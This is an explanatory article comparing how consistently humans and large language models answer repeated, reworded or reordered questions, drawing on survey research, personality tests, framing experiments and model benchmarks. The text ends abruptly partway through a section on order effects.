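# Do humans reason more consistently than large language models? The evidence on self-contradiction in people and in models

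## What counts as consistency, and how can people and models be compared?

In research on reasoning, consistency means giving compatible answers when nothing relevant has changed. An art dealer who calls a painting a forgery in the morning and genuine in the afternoon, without learning anything new about it, is inconsistent. Psychologists have documented such lapses in people for decades, and computer scientists now find many in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is hard to tell whether people or models are less consistent, partly because researchers use the word "consistency" for several things. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research from 2019 to 2025, found no agreed definition. Some papers didn't define the term, and some of the definitions contradicted one another.

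### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to give models psychological tests, write this as

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎ ; θ)

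where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it, and θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete.

The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so anything specific to a conversation has to be in the context window, the text the model takes as input when it produces its next words. An instance is one run of the model with one text in that window. Two people who open two chats are using two instances of the same weights, and neither instance has access to what the other wrote unless software copies it across.

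Chance enters when the software picks each token, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a high temperature, unlikely tokens turn up more often. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same text should lead to the same answer. Above zero, a model can contradict itself just because the software happened to pick different tokens.

Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of books, articles and websites. In the second, developers adapt it to follow instructions, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Raters often prefer true answers, but they can also prefer false ones. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text that reasons through the problem, before they answer.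 This text becomes part of the context window, so later words can build on it, and Ye and colleagues note that it can improve results on reasoning tasks.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same answer each time the same question is asked. A teacher lacks it if she gives an essay a B and then, a month later and with no memory of the essay, gives it a C. Psychologists measure it as test-retest reliability, which is how well a respondent's answers agree when the questions are repeated. With a model, researchers send the identical text many times and compare the responses.

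Another kind of inconsistency is a context effect, in which an answer changes because of wording, order or accompanying options that should not matter. For example, a shopper buys mince labelled "80% lean" but refuses the same mince labelled "20% fat". In models, context effects are easy to confuse with random variation from sampling. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling at a high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because it makes a model produce words that it would normally avoid. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) offers a method that removes this randomness. The researcher writes several paraphrases of a question, has the model answer each one by always choosing the most likely next word (greedy decoding), and records the share that lead to the most common answer. If seven of ten paraphrases lead to "Paris", the score is 0.7, and sampling played no part in the other three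 answers. Researchers can't remove random variation from people's answers in this way, so a shift between two wordings means little until they know how much the same people's answers shift when the identical question is asked twice.

A third kind of consistency is between beliefs. Suppose a man believes that his train leaves at six, that the station is half an hour away, and that he can leave home at a quarter to six and catch it. Each belief is plausible on its own, but they can't all be true. This kind of consistency is usually called coherence, and its standards come from logic, probability theory or decision theory (the theory of rational choice). The survey by Novikova and colleagues lists logical tests that researchers apply to models, such as negation (if a statement is true, its denial must be false) and transitivity (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z).

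People and models can also be inconsistent by acting against what they say. A driver might say that nobody should text at the wheel, then answer a message at the next red light. A chatbot that only talks takes few actions to compare with its statements, but a model with access to email or a web browser can state a rule and then break it.

Finally, a judgement can conflict with the reasons given for it. Suppose a manager hires an applicant because she went to his old school, but says he chose her because she had the most experience, when another applicant had more. He may sincerely believe his explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. It is separate from stability, since the manager could give the same false explanation every time.

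### When a changed answer is no contradiction

The definition applies only when nothing relevant has changed. A woman who says that a restaurant is open, then walks past its dark windows and says that it is closed, is not being inconsistent, because she has new information. The same is true of a model that changes its answer after the user pastes in the opening hours. Novikova and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent inconsistency may reflect a model adapting to a context or a user's needs.

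Whether a changed answer counts as inconsistent depends on what happened between the two answers and whether it bears on the question. New evidence, a better argument, or an arithmetic mistake the respondent has noticed does bear on it, but the questioner's tone of voice mostly does not. Repeating the question is a less clear case, because the questioner may be hinting that the first answer was wrong, which gives the respondent a weak reason to reconsider. The subject also matters, since what a person wants for dinner can change by the hour, while a fact such as the capital of Australia stays the same.

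Asking the same question twice is a cleaner test of consistency for models than for people. A person who answers in March and again in June may have changed her mind for good reasons that no experimenter recorded. Nothing comparable happens between two runs of the same weights on the same text, so long as the company has not replaced the weights behind the model's name. Real changes of mind make people look less consistent than they are, while memory of the first answer makes them look more consistent.

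### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two sets of answers match. On its own it flatters everybody, since two people flipping coins will agree about half the time. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a respondent answers 100 yes/no questions twice, says yes to half of them each time, and gives the same answer both times to 80. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This means the respondent's agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa below zero means agreement is worse than chance.

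*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes three ways to define chance agreement: every rater flips a fair coin, each rater flips a coin weighted to their own rate of positive answers, or all raters share one weighted coin. In the paper's example, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17. Kappa is 0.70, 0.69 or 0.68 respectively, so the choice of definition hardly matters in this example.

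The choice of chance baseline can determine whether a respondent with a strong habit of saying yes looks quite consistent or not consistent at all. Suppose someone says yes to 90 of 100 questions on both occasions, and 80 of her 100 answers stay the same. Two coins weighted 90 to 10 would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so with that baseline kappa is about −0.11. With a fair coin as the baseline, kappa is 0.6.

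### Consistency is not accuracy

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a case where the model's greedy answer, produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, is wrong and 15 further randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning. Repeating the question, a popular way to catch a model's fabrications, does not reveal these errors.

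Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked whether models that agree with themselves are safer to rely on. In each of their twelve tests, a model produces something with a stated property and then judges or solves what it produced. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. They tested ten models, most from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The tests covered 491 concepts and 3,951 trials. They corrected the scores for chance, using guessing among the available options as the baseline.

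The scores varied widely. When models gave an example of a concept and then checked it, they averaged 0.89. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The verdicts were fairly stable across repeated runs. Mancoridis and Hitzig re-ran 200 trials five times each, and on average 92% of a trial's runs matched its most common verdict.

For the clinical part, they used a catalogue of physician-confirmed mistakes that models had made in medical conversations. They measured how often each model repeated the known mistakes tied to each medical concept, controlling for its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged 90%. Across 440 pairs of a model and a concept, higher self-consistency was associated with more mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116 on a log-odds scale, so a rise of one standard deviation in consistency was associated with about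 a quarter higher odds of a mistake. The result was significant (p = 0.036) after accounting for correlation among results from the same model.

This evidence is weaker than the 440 data points suggest. The link holds only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where it made mistakes (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66), so the finding in effect rests on a handful of models. The study is observational, and half of the pairs rest on the equivalent of fewer than two catalogued mistakes. The link also weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of the twelve tests, in which a model produces and then endorses a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it sees would look consistent on many of these tests and would also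 accept its own omissions. Still, the study does not support the assumption that a more consistent model is more reliable.

### Two groups are not one mind

Much of the famous evidence on human inconsistency comes from between-subject designs, which give different versions of a question to different people. In 1999, Michael Birnbaum had one group rate how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group rate 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum proposed that people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, instead traced the effect to the response scale and the instructions. Under either explanation, no participant contradicted themselves, because each rated only one number.

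The same caution applies when the answers conflict. Suppose 70% of one group accept an operation when told its survival rate, and 50% of another group accept it when told its death rate. If the groups are large and people were assigned to them at random, researchers can infer that at least 20% of people would answer differently under the other description. They cannot tell which people, and the share could be as high as 80%. Equal percentages would not prove consistency either, because people who switch in opposite directions can cancel each other out.

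Detecting an actual contradiction requires a within-subject design, which puts both versions of a question to the same respondent. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) identifies three problems with this approach, namely practice, sensitisation (the first version alerts people to what the experiment is about) and carry-over from one answer to the next. A person who recognises the question may simply repeat her earlier answer. A within-subject test of a model can avoid these problems, because a researcher can put the two versions to separate instances of the same weights and nothing carries over. Researchers cannot remove a person's memory of the first version in this way.

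### Conditions of a fair comparison

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows; performance is what it does on a given occasion, with whatever gets in the way. One of his examples concerns image-recognition programs that labelled patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". This looks bizarre until one learns that the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict. Inconsistent answers are a fact about performance. The claim that a model has no stable view behind them is about competence, and it needs a test that was fair in at least these respects:

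1. The items must be the same, including their order and the permitted answers. Firestone adds that identical materials are sometimes not an identical task (a rat does not work for dollars). Published items carry a further risk, because a model may have met them in training and may reproduce the textbook answer.

2. The instructions must be the same, along with practice and room to think. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a case in which people had outperformed models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, the models nothing. When Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Forbidding a model its chain of thought is likewise a little like taking away a student's pen and paper.

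3. Access to earlier answers must be the same. A person who remembers her first answer is comparable to an instance that has its first answer in the context window. Separate instances are closer to a person who has forgotten. Fatigue is harder to match: as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, an algorithm can do any number of trials without tiring.

4. One person must stand against one clearly defined model unit. A hundred people who each answer once differ because they are different people, and the spread of a hundred runs of one model is no counterpart to that. The unit might be a single instance, or the weights across many instances, or a whole product with its tools and standing instructions, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to test. Whether beliefs belong to any of these, or to a character that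 the model plays, is a separate dispute.

People and models must also be scored by the same standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how critics could do this with language models, by expecting near-perfect scores from them while excusing human errors as slips. Novikova and colleagues start from the premise that "human communication naturally demonstrates" consistency, but a fair comparison would have to measure consistency in people too.

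## Do people and models give the same answer when asked twice?

Interviewers put the same political questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews, and some later changed back. Philip Converse, a political scientist, concluded in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many of the answers expressed no attitude. A person who had never thought about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private companies might pick an answer more or less at random, because the interviewer was waiting for one. If Converse was right, a language model that changes its answer from one run to the next is doing something people also do.

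### Weak opinions or no opinions?

Repeating a question does not settle whether Converse was right. Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question twice, and 68 give the same answer both times. Perhaps each person leans one way and gives that answer with probability 0.8. Their two answers then match if both follow the lean or both go against it, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Or perhaps 36 people always give the same answer, while the other 64 choose yes or no with equal probability each time and match half the time, which gives 36 + 32 = 68. Asking a third time doesn't help, because under either explanation about 52 people would give the same answer all three times.

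Christopher Achen (1975) argued that most people hold fairly steady political opinions, and that vague questions make their answers vary. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) found support for this view by averaging each person's answers to many questions about the same issue. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, and the averaged opinions were much more stable than the single answers.

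Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney (2019) found stable opinions mainly among people who knew which positions go together politically and who agreed with their own party. If vague questions were the main problem, nearly everyone's answers should be unstable, so they concluded that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves. A defender of Achen could reply that people who know little about politics also find the questions harder to interpret.

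Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that people with weaker party loyalties repeated their answers about as reliably as strong partisans, which fits Achen's view a little better. This doesn't contradict Freeder, Lenz and Turney, because party loyalty is not the same as political knowledge.

### How often people repeat themselves

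In one survey that Bang and colleagues used, people recruited online answered 14 questions about climate policy, taxes and other issues, and most answered them again ten days later. In 8.1% of cases, the second answer fell on the other side of the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Someone who took their usual side 96% of the time would switch about that often. The figure leaves out changes on the same side of the midpoint, such as from 7 to 5, so people repeated their exact answers less often than it might suggest.

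Park and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's accuracy with people's own consistency in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave them surveys, and had them answer the survey questions again two weeks later. A language model then predicted each person's answers, and its score was its accuracy divided by that person's consistency. If a man gives the same answer to 80% of the questions both times and the model predicts his answers to 60% of them correctly, the model scores 75%.

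On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model scored 83% when it had the interview, 82% when it had other survey answers, and 86% when it had both. With only demographic facts such as age and sex, it scored 74%. Even with the two-hour interview, the model predicted a person's answers less well than that person's own answers from another day did. These scores measure how well the model predicts people, not how consistent it is, since a model could predict badly while giving the same answer every time.

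Moral judgements change over short periods too. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?*, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people three times, about a week apart, about the same dilemmas, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants often changed their ratings, although nobody had given them a new argument.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect studies in which experts, including doctors and fingerprint examiners, unknowingly judged the same case twice and disagreed with themselves. The book's term for this is "occasion noise", meaning variation that depends on when someone makes the judgement.

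Models that mark written work show similar variation. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each scored 996 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. The GPT model gave the same score in 36% of comparisons, and the DeepSeek model in 72%. But the scale allowed fractions of a point, so even small differences counted as mismatches. The GPT model's scores differed by 0.24 points on average, which would probably matter more to a student than how often they matched exactly. The models also ranked the answers almost the same way each time. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, was between 0.935 and 0.977 for a single round of marking.

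### The same personality test for people and models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same questionnaires in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*. Sixty adults aged 18 to 30 took a Chinese version of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, and took it again two weeks later. The test has 12 questions for each of five traits, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5, so trait scores range from 12 to 60. Four models each took the test 100 times in separate runs.

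The table shows how strongly people's two scores correlated and how much each model's scores varied across runs. The model figures are standard deviations in points, calculated from the variances Wang and colleagues reported.

| Trait | People: retest correlation | ChatGLM3-6B | DeepSeek-V3/R1 | GPT-4o | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.889 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Agreeableness | 0.764 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
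| Conscientiousness | 0.837 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Neuroticism | 0.903 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Openness | 0.863 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the models were much less stable than the people. These figures don't establish that, because the human and model columns measure different things. A retest correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another. The standard deviation measures how far one model's score moves. To compare them, we need to know how much people differ from each other:

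typical movement in one person's score = spread among people × √(1 − retest correlation)

If the standard deviation of extraversion scores among people is 8 points, a correlation of 0.889 implies that one person's score typically moves by about 2.7 points, more than GPT-4o's 2.3. If the standard deviation is only 6 points, the typical movement is 2.0, less than GPT-4o's. Llama3.1-8B is less steady than people in both cases. The correlation of 0.764 for agreeableness means that some people's scores changed, although Wang and colleagues wrote that the variance for individual participants approached zero.

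Differences in average score also make it hard to compare the models with each other. DeepSeek's average agreeableness score was 57.9 out of 60, so it had little room to vary, while Llama3.1-8B averaged 40.7 and could vary in both directions. Part of DeepSeek's apparent stability may come from giving the most agreeable answer to nearly every question.

The study also included three reworded versions of the test. One replaced "I am a talkative and sociable person" with a question about how similar the respondent is to someone who is talkative and sociable. Another turned the statements into sentences to complete with words such as "rarely" or "often". When people took the same reworded version twice, the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.740 to 0.912, about the same as for the original.

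Some models' average scores changed considerably between versions. On the sentence-completion version, GPT-4o's conscientiousness score fell from 55.1 to 48.7, and DeepSeek's extraversion score rose from 46.4 to 52.1. ChatGLM3-6B often refused to answer two of the versions. The human correlations compare each version with itself, so they do not show whether people's scores also changed between versions.

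### Results from newer models

Most of these models were already old by 2026, and several newer studies found high stability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality questionnaire written for language models, which 25 models answered 30 times each. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher on every trait. Like the human figures above, this correlation measures whether respondents keep their places relative to one another, and it is higher than any of them. But the questionnaire was different, and only the people had two weeks between tests, when changes in mood, conversations or poor sleep could affect their answers.

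Single answers are less stable than scores built from many answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) asked 50 models the same three questions twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases, and their correlation was only 0.55. Another 35 questions appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same answer scale. Averaging each model's answers to these questions produced two sets of averages, which had a correlation of 0.915.

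Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found a similar pattern in people, where single answers varied but averages stayed fairly steady. Comparing a person's single answers with a model's average score would therefore be unfair to the person. The similarity doesn't show that people and models vary for the same reason, since averaging cancels random variation whatever its source.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 31 models complete workplace questionnaires 20 times as each of 30 Lithuanian employees. The average intraclass correlation ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The median was 0.87, and 23 of the 31 models matched or exceeded a published human figure of 0.78. Smaller versions of a model could do much worse, and GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.56. These results show how consistently models can play a part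 when every prompt restates who the employee is, so the models did not have to maintain an identity of their own.

Bang and colleagues found that language models can be more or less consistent than people, depending on the model. They asked models to answer the political survey as people with particular ages, party loyalties and other characteristics. With most of the usual ways of setting up these personas, Qwen3.8-27B switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, about twice the human rate of 8.1%. Some of these set-ups used a high temperature to vary the answers, which also made them less repeatable. With all but one kind of persona, Gemma-4-26B-A4B switched less often than people did.

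### Agreement and firmness

A model that answers yes with probability 0.8 gives matching answers in 68% of pairs, the same rate as the leaning person above. But researchers can raise a model's agreement rate by lowering its temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of yes becomes 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94, and the model gives matching answers in 89% of pairs. At a temperature of zero, it always answers yes.

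A second model might answer yes with probability 0.51. At a temperature of 1, only about half of its pairs of answers match. At a temperature of zero, it also answers yes every time, so it looks as consistent as the first model, or as one whose probability of yes is 0.99. Perfect agreement at temperature zero therefore doesn't show how strongly a model favors one answer. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports that some models produced character-for-character identical outputs in 40 repeated runs. The paper calls this "code-stability" to distinguish it from agreement between different versions of a test.

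Bang and colleagues found that Qwen personas based only on demographic and political facts had a retest correlation at 52% of the human level. This rose to 94% when the researchers applied the equivalent of a temperature of 0.05 to the same answer probabilities, without changing the model's weights or the descriptions of the people. The extra consistency also made the simulated public less realistic, because personas from the same party gave nearly the same answers.

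A model can also be very stable at an ordinary temperature without having a firm attitude. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. It presented each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1 and estimated the guaranteed amount at which each model would be indifferent. The standard deviation of this estimate was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but it was the least stable, because its standard deviation was the largest.

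They suggest that many newer models are so steady because they calculate the gamble's average payoff (10 tokens) and compare it with the guaranteed amount. Older OpenAI models also came closer to choosing this way when they wrote out their reasoning first. If this explanation is right, the stability comes from arithmetic and doesn't show a settled attitude to risk. Opinions about abortion or taxes have no such formula, so steady choices between gambles are weak evidence that a model would be equally steady about politics.

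With some models, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly instead of asking repeatedly, as Bang and colleagues did with Qwen and Gemma. This distinguishes a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99, even though both would always answer yes at temperature zero. Researchers can't do this with people, so they have to ask again and choose how long to wait. A longer wait gives people more time to forget their first answer, which a new model instance never has access to, but also more time to change their minds.

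## Do wording, order and context change answers more in people or in models?

People's answers vary somewhat when they hear the same question twice, and can change much more when its wording changes. Whether models' answers change more than people's depends on what is altered. Large models handle paraphrases about as well as people do. Many react more strongly than people to defaults and to yes/no wording, and some give different answers when a researcher relabels the options. A few of the strongest models from 2025 come close to people in the one experiment that tested them alongside older models.

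### Framing and question order in people

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 students to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first plan would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first plan was certain, and 72% of the students chose it. Another 155 students saw the same plans described by the number of deaths. Under the first plan, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first plan.

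This is a framing effect. Each student saw only one version, but the gap between the groups implies that at least half of the students would have answered the other version differently. Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known experiments with 36 separate samples, gave the problem to more than 6,000 people. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) reported the same effect at about half its original size (0.60 standard deviations, against 1.13).

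Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003) gave the same people both versions of several framing problems. Some changed their answers between versions, so framing can make a person contradict themselves. People who enjoy thinking hard changed their answers less often than others when they saw both versions, but when they saw only one, framing affected them as much as anyone else. They probably recognised the second version and stuck to their earlier answer.

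Psychologists also dispute whether the two versions mean the same thing. David Mandel (2014) pointed out that "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". If he is right, some of the people who look inconsistent were answering two different questions. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) removed the ambiguity and still found an effect.

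Question order can matter as much as wording. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley (1950) reported a survey from 1948 that asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Support for admitting American reporters was 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller shift on Communist reporters, from 55% to 75%.

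Here too, different people heard the two orders, and it is debatable whether the order changed anything relevant. Fairness gives someone who has just demanded access for American reporters a reason to offer the same to the other side. But he learned nothing new from the earlier question. He could have thought of fairness without it, though many people evidently didn't.

### Decoys and preference reversals in people

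A decoy is an option that few people want but that makes another option look better. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely describes offering 100 students two subscriptions to *The Economist*. The website alone cost $59, and 68 students chose it. The other 32 chose the website and the printed magazine for $125. He then offered another 100 students the same two options plus the printed magazine alone, also for $125. Nobody chose the printed magazine alone, but 84 chose the magazine and website, and 16 chose the website alone.

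This informal demonstration makes the decoy effect look more dependable than it is. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn (2014) tried to produce the effect 91 times, with various products and presentations, and found a reliable effect only 11 times. It works best when people compare options by a few numbers, and often vanishes when they see pictures or read ordinary descriptions. It does occur within a single person. When Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues (2013) asked people over many trials which of three rectangles had the largest area, a decoy rectangle shifted their choices.

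Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) had the same 173 students judge pairs of bets in two ways. The bets in each pair had nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

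Random wavering would produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding. They paid people according to their decisions, which should have made them more careful, but the reversals remained. Of the original experiments on the four effects, the one on reversals gives the clearest evidence that individuals contradict themselves.

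### Survey questions for people and models

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether nine models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, show the same survey effects as people. For example, they reversed the order of answers, or asked whether the government should "forbid" something instead of "not allow" it. Most of the models didn't shift in the ways that people do, but spelling mistakes changed their answers, which they don't noticeably do in people. All nine models were old by 2026, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

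Larger models did better in a consistency test that included people. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases, across translations, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across related questions on one topic. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3. On their measure, 0 means all the answers agree, and the maximum is about 0.46 when there are two possible answers.

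People took only two of these tests, both in English and on controversial American topics. In one, 81 people each answered several paraphrases of the same questions. In the other, another 84 people each answered related questions about one topic. On both tests, the large models were at least as consistent as the people. On the related questions, average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3.

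The scoring favored the models. People had to answer yes or no, while Moore and colleagues could read the probabilities the models gave each answer. A model that moves from 55% yes to 45% yes therefore scores close to zero for inconsistency. A person whose opinion shifts by the same amount may switch from yes to no, which counts as a complete reversal. But people saw all the paraphrases and could repeat their earlier answers, which should have made them look more consistent.

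An answer can also fail the test on related questions without being inconsistent. Someone can believe that euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal. This applies to both people and models, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Llama 3's inconsistency also varied by topic in much the same way as people's, with almost none on women's rights and a lot on euthanasia. It varied less in the version of Llama 3 that had only learned to predict text.

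No human scores exist for the other two tests. Most of the models were somewhat less consistent when they wrote an open-ended answer than when they picked from a list, and for one Japanese-language model the difference was 57%. People might do no better, but Moore and colleagues didn't test them because it is hard to find participants who speak several languages and will write long answers. For paraphrases, at least, the large models of 2024 were about as consistent as people.

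### Yes and no in moral dilemmas

If you think a nurse should report her colleague, you should answer yes when she asks "Should I report my colleague?" and no when she asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas that included this kind of change to people and to versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Most of the models, though not GPT-4o, leaned towards "no" however the question was worded, so their advice could flip with the wording. People showed no such lean.

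Unlike the previous bias, a bias toward inaction appeared in both the people and the models. People often judge it better to do nothing than to act, even when acting would have better results, and the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, also describes one of the comparisons, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

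Cheung told 404 Media, a technology news site, that the yes/no result surprised her because people don't show it. That is true for these dilemmas, but survey researchers have long found that some people tend to agree with almost any statement, including a statement and its opposite.

A later paper, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026), argues that the flips don't show a change in moral judgement. It describes the effect with a short formula:

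P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here P is the probability that the model favors an action, and θ is its lean towards that action. The effect of the wording is m, which is added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. A larger s makes the model less decisive. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and both m and s are 1. The model favors the action 82% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other, so its usual advice flips. If θ is 3, the same push gives 98% and 88%, and the advice stays the same. Researchers can cancel the push by using both wordings and averaging the two values before applying σ. In the first example this gives 62%, a weak lean in favor.

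If the formula is right, a model that reverses its answer may lean only weakly towards one side and respond strongly to wording, rather than hold two conflicting moral views. This matters to a researcher who wants to know what a model values, but it is less reassuring to the nurse, who asks once and gets an answer that may depend on how the question was worded.

### Labels and formatting

A model's answer can change because of details that have no obvious connection with the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" strongly affected models' answers to moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold, because the way the options were presented had distorted them.

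A model may keep choosing A because that option comes first or because it is labeled A. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities separately with questions from the World Values Survey. They tested position by reversing the options, so that "very important" moved from A to D, and labels by replacing the letters with other letters or with the numbers 0 to 3.

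They also checked whether the instability came from how they read the model's answers. They tried using the probability of the option's label, the probability of the whole answer, and the text the model wrote. The answers varied considerably with format under all three methods, so the instability isn't just a result of probabilities differing from what the model would have written.

People can also be sensitive to labels if the labels carry meaning. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked Germans to rate how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, from −5 to 0. Respondents apparently took negative numbers to mean failure, and low positive numbers to mean only a lack of success. Labelling an option 2 instead of C seems to give a model much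 less information about how to answer a question on the importance of family.

These results come from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how sensitive the newest models are. They also don't include a matching human score for each change of label. Still, Tjuatja and colleagues' results agree with them, and this seems to be the kind of inconsistency that models share least with people.

### When order leads to a worse choice

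An order effect may do little harm if it only breaks ties, as when a recruiter always picks the first of two equally good job applicants. It is more serious if the order leads her to pick the first when she would otherwise prefer the second. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, distinguish these cases by showing a model two options in both orders, many times, at two temperatures.

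| Model's preference for option a over b | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Chooses a in both orders | Chooses a more than half the time |
| Fragile | Chooses by position | Chooses a more than half the time |
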